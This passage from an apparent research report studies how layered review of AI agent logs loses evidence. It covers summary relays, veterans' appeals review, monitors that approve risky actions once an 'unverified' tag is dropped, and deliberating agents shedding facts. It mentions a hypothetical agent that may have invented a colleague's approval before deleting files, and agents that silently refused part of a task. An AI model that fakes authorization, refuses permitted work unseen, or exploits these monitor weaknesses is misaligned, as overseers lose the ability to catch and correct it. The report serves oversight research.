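| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 40% |

Changing agents caused little or no loss, and Astra did slightly better with a fresh agent. For the two stronger models, Sol and Astra, most of the loss came from writing notes from earlier notes. Giving the writer the full record recovered 70% of Sol's loss and 82% of Astra's without making the notes longer. For Terra, compressing the record once did about as much damage as repeating the compression.

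These figures have wide margins of error because they cover only ten worlds per model. The 95% interval for Astra's repeated-compression loss runs from 0.40 to 1.84 marks. Picking the worlds with the largest losses also tends to exaggerate the effect, since some of those losses will be partly due to bad luck in the relay. Liu tested notes written from the full record on more worlds for the two stronger models. On all 56 worlds, Sol lost an average of 0.64 marks, and these notes recovered 0.39 of them, or about 61%. On the 29 worlds tested with Astra, they recovered 0.45 of 0.54. The benefit is much smaller in marks on a typical world, but repeated compression still accounts for most of the loss.

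### Longer notes and different instructions

Longer notes greatly improved the relay's score. In Sol's ten worst worlds, it rose from 1.65 with 300-character notes to 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, but 3,000 characters brought no further improvement. The score with full memory was 4.24, so 1,500-character notes closed most of the gap even though they were written from other notes. Notes of that length closed about two-thirds of the gap for Astra and a little over a third for Terra.

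Summarizing a summary lost much less when the writer could write a longer note, presumably because the writer could include observations whose importance wasn't yet clear. This weakens the strongest form of the pessimistic view. Liu treats a longer note as a partial substitute for the full record. Still, a 300-character note written from the full record did about as well as an ordinary relay note five times as long, so access to the record was the more efficient remedy.

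Telling the writer to produce a better kind of note did not help much. Liu tried three sets of instructions with Sol on the same ten worlds:

| Instructions to the writer | Note length | Score | Score with ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the inherited note and revise it | 300 characters | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 characters | 1.57 | 1.65 |
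| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 600 characters | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what was verified and record what could not be explained | 1,500 characters | 3.49 | 3.83 |

The last of these seems the most promising for oversight, since it calls for the unexplained observations that a later reader might need. But the published result is for 1,500 characters, where the ordinary relay had already recovered most of its loss, leaving little to gain, so it doesn't rule out a benefit in shorter notes. Small differences in either direction also don't mean much with one model and ten worlds. The clearest comparison is at 300 characters, where neither set of instructions came close to the 3.47 that Sol scored with notes of the same length written from the full record.

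### Why lost observations don't come back

Liu attributes the loss to writers not yet knowing which observations matter. Notes mostly contain conclusions, but some rules take several lives to work out. Until then, the evidence for such a rule is scattered observations with no clear meaning. The writer leaves one out because it looks unimportant. The next agent makes an observation that would have explained it, but has no record of the earlier one to compare it with.

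If this is right, the loss should be small in worlds that take only one or two lives to understand, and it was. In the 13 worlds that Sol could solve within two lives when it kept its memory, the relay lost 0.03 marks. It lost 0.62 in the 20 worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that Sol never solved.

The contents of the notes also fit this explanation. Another model checked each note against a list of the world's rules. When one of Sol's relay notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but the next note supplied a missing rule only 14% of the time. The share of rules in the notes rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, then stopped rising. The 89% and 14% rates may explain this, because they imply that writers drop as many rules as they add once a note holds a little over half of them. On the same group of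 mostly difficult worlds, notes written from the full record correctly stated 47% of the rules, compared with 24% for ordinary relay notes.

In the ten worlds where Sol lost the most, 65% of the statements in its later notes described what had happened in a single game, 18% were false and 16% were true general rules. The writers were passing on observations, but evidently too few of the ones that later mattered.

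Liu links this to research on iterated learning, which studies what happens when each learner sees only the previous learner's output. In theoretical models, their output drifts away from the original evidence and towards what the learners already expected. Reviewers' summaries of summaries would similarly drift towards the usual conclusion about a run, which in most cases is that nothing went wrong.

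Suppose that in the storage example, the agent also edits its own task file in entry 58. Agents routinely do this, so a reviewer who summarizes the log in batches of 100 entries leaves the edit out of the first summary. Entry 347 later traces the colleague's approval to a note in that file. The edit starts to matter only at this point, because the agent may have written the note itself.

A reviewer working on the last batch has the earlier summary and entries 301 to 400. She can see that nobody checked with the colleague, so she may still flag the run, but she has no reason to suspect that the agent invented the approval. The first reviewer made no obvious mistake, since entry 58 looked routine at the time. A reviewer who reached entry 347 and then searched the whole log for changes to the task file would quickly find entry 58.

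### From games to oversight

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real oversight. Liu's worlds are small and artificial, the six models come from only two providers, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the agents learned the rules of a game, whereas reviewers judge what another agent did. Liu does not expect the size of the loss to carry over to real work, and claims only that the three parts can be measured and came in the same order for the models tested. The claim about order is slightly too strong, since for Terra a single compression caused slightly more loss than repeated compression.

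The relay also differs somewhat from layered review. Each agent in the relay adds a new life's worth of evidence to the note it inherits. This resembles a running summary of a long task, where a model repeatedly adds the latest part of a log to its existing summary. In the simplest kind of layered review, the first reviewer reads the whole log and the later ones only shorten the result. The first reviewer has a better chance than the relay's writers of connecting entries 58, 212 and 347, because it sees all three at once. But if it misses the connection, the later reviewers get no new evidence that could correct the mistake. Large schemes often combine the two approaches, because reviewers have to summarize a log in pieces when it doesn't fit in one model's context window.

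Some evidence from people is more encouraging. Liu based the experiment on one by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for each other. The chains learned about as quickly as individuals who could play as many lives as they liked. Each person in a chain had two lives and didn't face a new starting situation every time, so they could pass on a route as well as a rule. Nobody has tested people on Liu's worlds, so it isn't clear whether people would lose less than the models or whether the lessons from the video games were easier to pass on.

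Based on the experiment, Liu advises keeping the full record and writing every new summary from it. Liu says this uses storage rather than context, because the agent doing the work still reads only the short note. But whoever writes the note has to read the full record, which grows with each handoff. Over eight lives, writing the seven notes that get passed on means reading 28 lives' worth of records, compared with seven in the ordinary relay. For a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts, having every layer reread everything would defeat the purpose of summarizing. Rereading is much more feasible for the small number of runs that reach the upper layers, where a reviewer could open the original log before shortening the summary again.

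## The case that another review layer does not restore what was left out

One remedy is to add a reviewer who checks the summary, or the verdict based on it, before it goes any further. This takes less work than rereading the record at every layer, but critics reply that the reviewer has little chance of noticing what the text leaves out. If the reviewer then approves the text, the next reader will trust it more, although it contains no more evidence.

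The best test of whether another review layer helps is an unintended experiment at a US agency that reviewed a random selection of its draft decisions.

### A randomized test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Veterans who disagree with a decision by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can appeal to its Board of Veterans' Appeals. Most of these appeals concern disability payments. Veterans who lose there can appeal to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which can reverse the Board's decision but far more often sends the case back to the Board.

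A typical file has thousands of pages of exhibits, and each judge has to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a 2019 opinion article by two researchers who studied the Board. Douglas Massey, president of the union for the staff attorneys who draft the decisions, testified at a 2023 hearing that the attorneys must look at the whole record afresh for each decision, and that a quota of 156 decisions a year makes this "actually impossible" (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). If he is right, drafts may well leave out evidence before any quality reviewer sees them.

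The Board set up its quality review program in 1998. Its stated goals were to measure accuracy and reduce remands. A team of experienced full-time attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum suggesting a correction, and the judge could still change the decision because it hadn't gone out yet.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the review worked. During that period the attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in other respects. If the review improved decisions, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed ones, or the court should have sent fewer of them back.

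The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as precise. With tens of thousands of reviewed drafts, the study would probably have detected any improvement large enough to matter.

The reviewers' approval was also a poor guide to whether a decision was sound. According to SIEPR, veterans were about as likely to appeal a decision that reviewers had declared error-free as one that nobody had reviewed. When veterans appealed these "error-free" decisions, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them.

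### What the reviewers counted as an error

The Board reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95% for more than a decade. Suppose the attorneys review 100 drafts and find errors in six, for an accuracy rate of 94%. They write six memoranda, and the other 94 decisions go out unchanged. Even if the judges correct all six, the remand rate can't fall much unless those six include a large share of the decisions the court would have sent back. The court's treatment of the "error-free" decisions suggests that the drafts the attorneys actually flagged didn't include a large share of them.

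The program's effect depended heavily on what the attorneys were willing to call an error, and they were very lenient. SIEPR reports that they found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions, so they overlooked, or chose not to count, most of what the court objected to. This comparison is more informative than the overall accuracy rate because both groups judged the same texts.

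Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program's failure was "likely by design". Finding more errors would have helped veterans, but every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board presented to Congress as evidence of its performance. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) adds that such performance measures affect an agency's funding.

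In 2010 the VA's own general counsel questioned how the accuracy rate could be so high when the court remanded so many cases. David Ames, who ran the review office and later co-wrote the study, told Stanford News that its attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further, arguing that the Board used the program to appease Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

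That last claim is about motive and comes partly from a former insider who had designed a pilot for a different kind of quality review. The finding that review made no difference doesn't depend on it. A well-meaning agency could get the same result by asking its reviewers not to second-guess judges and then treating the reviewers' silence as approval.

A more important limitation for layered review is that the experiment measured appeals and remands but did not count the pieces of evidence missing from each draft. The paper favors an explanation based on incentives and definitions, and doesn't claim that the attorneys failed because they read the wrong text. The results are good evidence that an expert layer can certify decisions without improving them, but only indirect evidence that reviewers can't restore what a draft leaves out. A program with stricter standards might have done better.

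Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, consider how to build a review layer. Reviewers from outside the deciding office are more independent than insiders but know less about the work. A demanding standard may not last, because pressure to report good figures can make reviewers more lenient without a formal rule change, as had happened at one agency. They also want reviewers to examine earlier steps, such as how thoroughly staff assembled the record, and the work of the people who write the drafts. Reviewers who examine only the final decision may never find out where the mistake happened.

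Ho and colleagues do not oppose second reviewers in general. They suggest that an agency could assign a colleague to follow a case alongside the official who will decide it, and to comment before the decision is final. They cite experimental evidence that peer review may help at this early stage. Unlike a reader of finished drafts, this colleague would see the evidence before someone else had decided what to mention.

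### 92% accurate and 80% remanded

The Board still reviews drafts, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the current version of the program in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). GAO reports that in fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts for appeals under the system that VA introduced in 2019, an accuracy rate of 91.9%.

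Reviewers now work through checklists and, out of respect for the judges' discretion, look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". A reviewer who finds a possible error takes it to a meeting. The office can send the judge a memorandum only if most of the review attorneys and their chief agree that it is an error. The judge can then accept the suggestion, fix the problem some other way, ask for reconsideration or do nothing.

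The Board doesn't track which of these the judge does. GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under the new system contained an error by the Board's own definition. Judges may have corrected some of these errors before the decisions went out, but without tracking, the Board can't tell how many, or whether its reviews removed any errors at all. Board officials told GAO they weren't sure tracking would be useful, since judges have the final say.

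The accuracy rate is itself a summary, and the Board could not produce the original error data behind it for two of the four years that GAO examined. Staff tried to reconstruct the figures from old memoranda and emails, but the rates that GAO calculated from the reconstruction didn't match those the Board had given it. For the new system, one official chose the data and did the calculation by hand, and nobody checked the result.

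GAO also found that from fiscal year 2019 through 2022, the court wholly or partly remanded more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. Both this figure and the 92% accuracy rate can be true because they describe different groups of cases. The Board says that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions, so out of every 100, fewer than eight reach the court and about six come back. By the Board's own count, about eight in 100 contain an error. Veterans also choose which decisions to appeal, so the 80% remand rate can't be applied to the decisions they don't appeal.

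The remand rate alone therefore doesn't discredit the accuracy rate. The experiment is much more damaging because it shows what happened to the particular decisions reviewers had cleared.

GAO's breakdown of errors is more encouraging about what reviewers can find. From fiscal year 2020 through 2022, 14% of the errors recorded in cases under the new system were failures to address an issue properly before the Board, and another 12% were failures to address a theory or argument for granting the claim. About a quarter of the recorded errors were omissions. Reviewers could hardly have found these by reading the draft alone, because they needed to know what the veteran had raised. An appeal provides something like a list of that, but an AI agent's log usually doesn't come with one.

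### The Board's reply

The Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, defended its record at the same House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing. When the court's judges rule on the merits, he said, they uphold about 500 Board decisions a year and reverse only one or two dozen. About 78% of appeals end in a remand that no judge of the court has looked at. Arnold compared these remands to settlements between lawyers. Most send the case back for the Board to decide again and explain more fully why it couldn't grant something, and relatively few veterans end up with higher monthly payments.

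Most remands depend on whether the Board gave adequate reasons. Board officials argued to GAO that this standard is subjective because the statute doesn't define it, and that it gives the court broad discretion to send cases back.

Arnold is right that a remand doesn't show that the Board reached the wrong outcome. If the Board doesn't discuss a doctor's letter, the veteran may still lose after the Board has considered it. But officials at the court told GAO that when VA agrees to a remand, it is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error, or accepting that it needs more information before deciding. The small number of reversals is also weak evidence that the original decisions were sound, because when the Board hasn't dealt with some of the evidence, the natural remedy is a remand that makes it do so.

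The reply is an even weaker defense of the review program, because one of the program's stated goals was to reduce remands, whether or not they changed who won, and it did not reduce them. By 2023, Board officials were telling GAO that reducing the court's remands was not their goal.

More recent figures suggest little has changed. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, using data through fiscal year 2025, finds that the court still returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews. CCK represents veterans in these cases, so it has an interest here, but its figure is consistent with GAO's. In 2023 GAO made four recommendations to the Board, including written rules for calculating the accuracy rate and a plan for studying the causes of remands. GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*, an undated web page, lists all four as open. A 2025 House bill would have the Board measure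 errors and correct them before the final decision where practicable, according to Congress.wiki's *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025*.

### Why striking out is easier than adding

The Board's reviewers had reasons to go easy on their colleagues. Language models don't have careers at the agency they review, but an experiment from August 2026 suggests that one difficulty would remain even if every reviewer were perfectly motivated.

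*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write answer keys, software tests and grading rules for other AI systems. An answer key should list everything that counts as correct, so it can fail by including something wrong or leaving out something right. When the researchers planted both kinds of error in keys and asked models to review them, the models caught the wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as the omissions.

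A reviewer can question a wrong item in the key because it is on the page. To find a missing item, she has to think of it herself, which whoever wrote the key has already failed to do. The same difference applies to inventions and omissions in a summary.

Precision (here, the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are listed) make the difference clearer. Suppose a complete key has ten answers, and a model writes a key with eight items, six of them correct:

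| Stage | Items listed | Correct items listed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| A reviewer strikes both wrong items | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Another reviewer strikes a correct item by mistake | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

F1 combines precision and recall into a single score with a maximum of 1. The first reviewer raises it from 0.67 to 0.75 without recovering any of the four missing answers, so someone looking only at the score would conclude that the key had become more complete. A reviewer who only deletes answers can never raise recall, and every mistaken deletion lowers it. Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of review pushes a key further towards omission.

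The models sometimes reported errors in keys that had none. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rate was 0.30 for wrong inclusions (interval 0.22 to 0.40) and 0.09 for omissions (interval −0.01 to 0.20). The ratio is then closer to three than to six or seven. But the interval for omissions includes zero, so the reviewers may not have been detecting them at all. The result applies only to the one review method the researchers tested.

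One task showed further signs of the same weakness in how models write lists. A model saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all the words that fit. As models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the F1 score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while the score for writing the list rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The models understood the rule, since they scored about 0.99 when asked to turn it into a short program instead.

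Omissions were also the most common error in practice, outnumbering other errors ten to one in the answer keys of a system that had scored 43,227 items. This evidence is weaker than the rest because a model judged which keys were wrong, whereas in the main experiments the researchers could determine the answers without a model.

Reasoning before answering can help, though most of the tests required the model to answer straight away. When GPT-5.1 could reason first on a task with a simple rule, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008. Reasoning was less dependable for writing software tests, where no short rule captures everything a correct program might do. On that task, it reduced the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.274 to 0.096 but didn't help GPT-5.1. These models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

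Whether a stronger model would escape the problem in layered review depends on what it can read. Someone reviewing an answer key can sometimes think of a missing answer because she knows the subject. In the storage example, general knowledge won't reveal entry 347, so even a clever reviewer needs the log. With the log, she can judge whether each entry belongs in the summary. This turns the search for omissions into a series of judgments, a kind of task the models in these experiments did much better.

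The repairs that Chen and colleagues tried are consistent with this. They expected a model could fix its own lists by sampling candidates and verifying them, but the repaired lists scored no better than a single attempt. Using an answer known to be right was much more effective. The researchers ran a known-correct program through each set of model-written software tests and threw out any set that rejected it. Before this check, the tests wrongly rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs, while the sets that remained rejected 5% or less. But only 5% to 39% of the sets remained, so the check was much better at exposing bad tests than at supplying good ones.

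### When reviewers discuss the case

Another way to add review is to have several models discuss a case before anyone decides. If each has read a different part of the record, one may supply what another left out. This gives discussion an advantage over a single reviewer who sees only a summary.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured whether facts are lost during discussion. They used 710 moral dilemmas that had divided readers of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,044 disputed public issues from news articles. GPT-5 split the background to each question into short, checkable facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understood or answered the question.

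Each agent in a discussion started with a position of yes or no and some of the facts, and together the agents had the full background. They exchanged answers for three rounds, and after each round another model checked which facts still appeared in at least one agent's answer. The table shows the share of critical facts that still appeared in groups where every agent read every other agent's answers.

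| Model | Questions | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Moral dilemmas | 79% | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | News issues | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | Moral dilemmas | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 | News issues | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Moral dilemmas | 95% | 85% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 | News issues | 92% | 80% | 72% |

Every group lost critical facts in every round. Groups kept an average of between 69% and 92% of them per round, so even the best group lost more than a fifth in three rounds. GPT-4.1 did worst when the agents passed answers along a chain, keeping only 27% of the critical facts in the news issues. For the two newer models, the arrangement of the agents made little difference. Wan and colleagues also tried common changes to the discussion design, but substantial losses remained.

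Meanwhile the agents came to agree. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when a group splits evenly between yes and no and zero when everyone gives the same answer. Entropy was much lower in the models' discussions than in discussions among people on social media. The agents tended to settle on positions the underlying model already favored. A reader who saw several reviewers agree might assume they had pooled their evidence, when their final answers contained less of it than they had started with.

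This is evidence about what agents write, and they may have access to more facts than they repeat. An agent might leave a fact out of its third answer because it already came up in the first round, just as people in conversation don't restate every fact each time they speak. Anyone with the complete transcript could still find it. But layered review usually passes on only the final answers, so the next layer doesn't see the facts they leave out.

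The labels for which facts were critical are also somewhat uncertain. Human annotators matched GPT-5's labels about 77% of the time and agreed with one another only moderately. Still, the score for critical facts was consistently higher than the score for all facts, so the models were at least losing a larger share of the minor details. The questions also asked for opinions on contested matters, and agents deciding whether another agent broke a rule might preserve specific facts more carefully.

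Unlike a fixed summary, a discussion could allow a single malicious agent to insert false information when fewer of the original facts remain to contradict it. Adding an unreliable reviewer could make the final text both shorter and less accurate.

### What brought missing evidence to light at Anthropic

Anthropic has described two failures in which staff were already reviewing the work, but the missing information was outside what they reviewed. One is in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is. Agents had refused to do part of a task, and nobody noticed for three days because staff were following the work through scores and summaries.

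A refusal is easy to miss because it leaves work undone. A score can show how well the agents did the work they accepted, and a summary can describe that work accurately, without either showing that something is missing. A second person watching the same scores and summaries would probably have missed the refusal too. To notice sooner, someone would have had to compare the agents' output with everything they had been told to do, or open the logs.

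In the other failure, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three internet incidents but missed a fourth, which came to light only through the files that staff assembled for METR. More reviewers could have reread every transcript in the scan, or checked the reports on all three incidents, without finding the fourth. METR's involvement helped before METR had reviewed anything, because preparing the files made staff gather material from outside the earlier search.

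Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had asked Anthropic about this weakness. In a follow-up letter, his office listed the questions it said the company had not fully answered, including which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Answering either question requires a list of all the runs that took place, compiled separately from the scan, to show which runs the scan left out.

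## Which evidence drops out first

The harm a summary does depends on which facts it leaves out as well as how many. If it mostly leaves out doubts, sources and limits, every claim in it can look firmer than it was.

Experiments suggest that language models tend to keep statements of what happened and drop the words that indicate how far to believe them. Officials who decide benefit claims leave out some of the same things, although the figures for officials are harder to interpret.

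### A news story relayed 100 times

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a version of the telephone game with AI models. They wrote a 195-word news story about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the story and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." They then gave a fresh copy of the model only the resulting message and the same instruction, and continued this way for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times and tracked 26 elements of the story, including hedges (words or phrases that mark a claim as uncertain).

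On average, 8.8 of the 26 elements survived, in messages that had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off at about nine. If every step had kept the same share of the remaining elements, about 21 would have been left after 20 steps. The chains evidently contained both very durable and very fragile facts.

| Type of element | Number tracked | Survival after 100 steps |
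|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | 100% |
| Sum of money and other quantities | 4 | More than 50% |
| Organization | 1 | 50% |
| People's names | 3 | Between 25% and 50% |
| Dates | 4 | 35% |
| Vote count | 1 | 30% |
| Percentages, quotations and durations | 7 | Less than 25% |
| Attributed claims and hedges | 5 | Less than 25% |

Attributed claims and hedges had a half-life of one step, so about half were lost after a single message. One of these claims was a councilman's objection that the timetable was unrealistic. Without it, the story still covers the city's plan but no longer includes the case against it. This early loss matters more for oversight than the result after 100 steps, since nobody runs review schemes with 100 layers.

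The ranking by type is less certain than the overall pattern. It comes from one story with one to four elements of each type, so the 100% for places is based on a single word, "Riverside". Position may also have mattered, since the place, the sum and the number of libraries are all in the opening sentence, while the hedges come much later. But the project's two-year duration is also in the opening sentence, and it disappeared quickly.

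The instruction is a bigger limitation. The model was asked for "the important parts" but not told how the reader would use them, so it could reasonably have treated a hedge in a story about libraries as unimportant. A reviewer looking for misconduct would normally get more specific instructions. The experiment also used only one model.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found similar losses when a text contained several points of view. One text set out three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data, and after 100 steps an average of 0.91 of the three remained. In another test, which combined four arguments about a policy dispute, the kinds of argument that earlier research found more persuasive kept 25% of their main content, while weaker kinds kept 14%. The gap mostly disappeared when each text contained only one argument. An environmental argument for allowing apartment buildings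 kept 34% of its content alone and 14% when combined with the others.

Arguments for and against the policy were about equally likely to drop out, so the model was not favoring one side. A weak point seems more likely to drop out when stronger ones surround it. In the storage example, entry 347 is surrounded by 399 others, most of them about files that the agent actually deleted.

### What readers noticed

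The researchers also recruited about 200 people for each type of text and gave them either the original or a version that had gone through the whole chain. On four factual questions about the library story, readers of the original averaged 81% correct and readers of the relayed version averaged 42%. Most of the second group knew the project's cost and level of public support, but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, and 1% could identify the councilman who opposed it.

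These readers did sense that something was missing, rating the relayed story 2.86 out of 7 for sufficiency, compared with 3.49 for the original. But they could not have inferred from that general sense that a councilman had objected.

The finding that relayed text seems more credible comes from different material, a set of short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. On a 7-point scale, readers rated the credibility of a very cautious text at 3.78 in its original form and 4.42 after the chain. The rating for a text full of exaggerated certainty rose from 3.42 to 4.31. Because the material differed, the experiment doesn't show that the same people trusted a text more while learning less from it, although both effects could easily occur together.

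These ten sweetener texts had the same factual content but expressed very different degrees of confidence. They began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness, and all ended close to 4.4. The cautious texts became more confident and the exaggerated ones more moderate. Readers had some reason to prefer the toned-down version of the exaggerated text, but someone making a decision can no longer tell from the wording how strong the original evidence was.

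### From "may" to "is"

Other models also change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models from different families to paraphrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, or to rewrite them for a newspaper or a patient. Averaged over these tasks, each model changed the degree of certainty in between 30% and 49% of its outputs. The figure reached 75% for newspaper versions.

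When paraphrasing, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a statement as to lower it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had suggested as a possibility.

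Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in some cases. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, but in the radiology sentences it accumulated. A Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Judgments about certainty are subjective, and the human annotators agreed only weakly. The judge was another model, and it matched the average human view better than a typical annotator did. The direction of the effect is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

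These results seem at odds with the sweetener texts, where exaggerated claims became more cautious. The difference may arise because models move all claims towards moderate confidence, and careful scientific and medical writing usually starts below that level. Either way, a lack of space can't fully explain the loss of hedges, because there is little need to shorten a single sentence when paraphrasing it.

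Summaries also drop some kinds of hedges more often than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries mainly removed conversational hedges, which left the formal ones relatively more prominent. Agents often express doubts informally in their reasoning, so a summary that sounds suitably cautious might still omit the agent's admission that it was guessing.

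### How an unverified approval becomes an approval

A claim's verification status is whether anyone has checked it and, if so, who. In the storage example, entry 212 contains the claim that a colleague approved the deletion, and entry 347 contains its verification status. A summary that included only the claim would be accurate in a narrow sense, since the agent did report an approval.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how much this kind of omission changes a monitor's decision. The test used 40 requests that an agent should carry out only with permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. A monitor read each request with a short note and either approved or refused it. The request stayed the same across four versions of the note: one with no claim about permission, one with a planning agent's claim of authorization marked UNVERIFIED, one with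 the authorization stated as plain fact, and one with it marked VERIFIED.

The table shows average approval rates for the five monitors, out of eleven, that clearly responded to the warning.

| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Plain claim | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
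| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Removing the warning had almost the same effect as verifying the claim. The monitors did not treat a missing verification status as a reason to ask for one. The other six monitors approved between 65% and 100% of the requests even with the warning, so a faithful summary would not have helped them much.

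The plain note also left out the planning agent, so it removed the source of the claim as well as the warning. Hu therefore tried a note that described the claim only as "requester-reported". Llama-3.1-8B approved only 19% of the requests, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 87%, compared with 16% when the note included the word UNVERIFIED. At least for some models, naming the source is evidently a poor substitute for saying that nobody checked the claim.

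Monitors also approved plainly harmful requests from two existing benchmarks more often when a note claimed a supervisor had authorized them. The average approval rate rose from 16% to 30% on one benchmark and from 53% to 74% on the other.

### Where the warning disappears

Ordinary summarizing can remove the warning without any attacker. Hu had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, compare rewritten notes with the originals. The summarizers dropped the verification status completely in 10% to 13% of 60 notes, depending on the judge. The figure was 17% when it included notes that only weakened the status. Nearly all the complete losses came from the smallest summarizer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

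Memory compressors, which are models that write a shortened note for an agent to store and use later, did much worse. The five that Hu tested lost the status in 36% to 90% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B lost it in none of 12 notes as a summarizer but in 90% of 50 notes as a memory compressor. The two tests used different material, but the contrast suggests that the type of rewriting can matter more than the model's ability.

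Separate research has found the same problem and calls it "authority collapse". When memory systems merge and rewrite stored notes, they can keep a claim but drop the limits its source set on how to use it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such research, reports that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model.

Hu then tested the steps as a chain. One model proposed an action with an unverified authorization, a second summarized the proposal, a third compressed the summary for memory, and a monitor decided whether to approve the action. Monitors at the end of this chain approved risky actions more often than monitors that saw the original warning: 81% versus 5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 67% versus 4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 57% versus 0% for Qwen2.5-14B.

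With the warning in place, however, the three monitors also rejected between 47% and 100% of 16 harmless requests. After the pipeline, they rejected none. Qwen2.5-14B had been rejecting every request, safe or risky, so for that monitor the warning worked more like a general alarm than like evidence about a particular request.

To check whether the summarizer's very small size was the problem, Hu replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B and kept the rest of the pipeline. Words about verification survived in 98% of cases, up from 59%. Yet the two monitors still approved many of the risky actions: the rate fell from 58% to 48% for one and from 53% to 43% for the other. The new summaries often stated the authorization in the main clause and added something like "Verification not available" at the end. A test that only counts surviving facts would give these summaries a nearly perfect score, although a caveat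 in that position had little effect on the monitors' decisions.

Telling monitors to distrust unverified claims did not reliably solve the problem either. Hu instructed six of them to approve an action only if someone had explicitly verified its authorization. This eliminated the effect of losing the warning for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but increased it for the smallest Qwen model in the test. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many harmless requests whose authorization had been verified.

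The nine open-weight monitors in the main test are small by current standards, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, inexpensive model. The exact approval rates are therefore probably a poor guide to how the best monitors available now would perform. But the difficulty doesn't depend on size, because a monitor that receives only "authorized" can't determine whether the original had a warning attached without requesting more information.

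### Limits that vanish from the task

A reviewer has to know a rule to recognize that an agent broke it. Agents often lose their users' rules during compaction, when software replaces an agent's long history with a summary because the context window is nearly full. The agent then continues from the summary.

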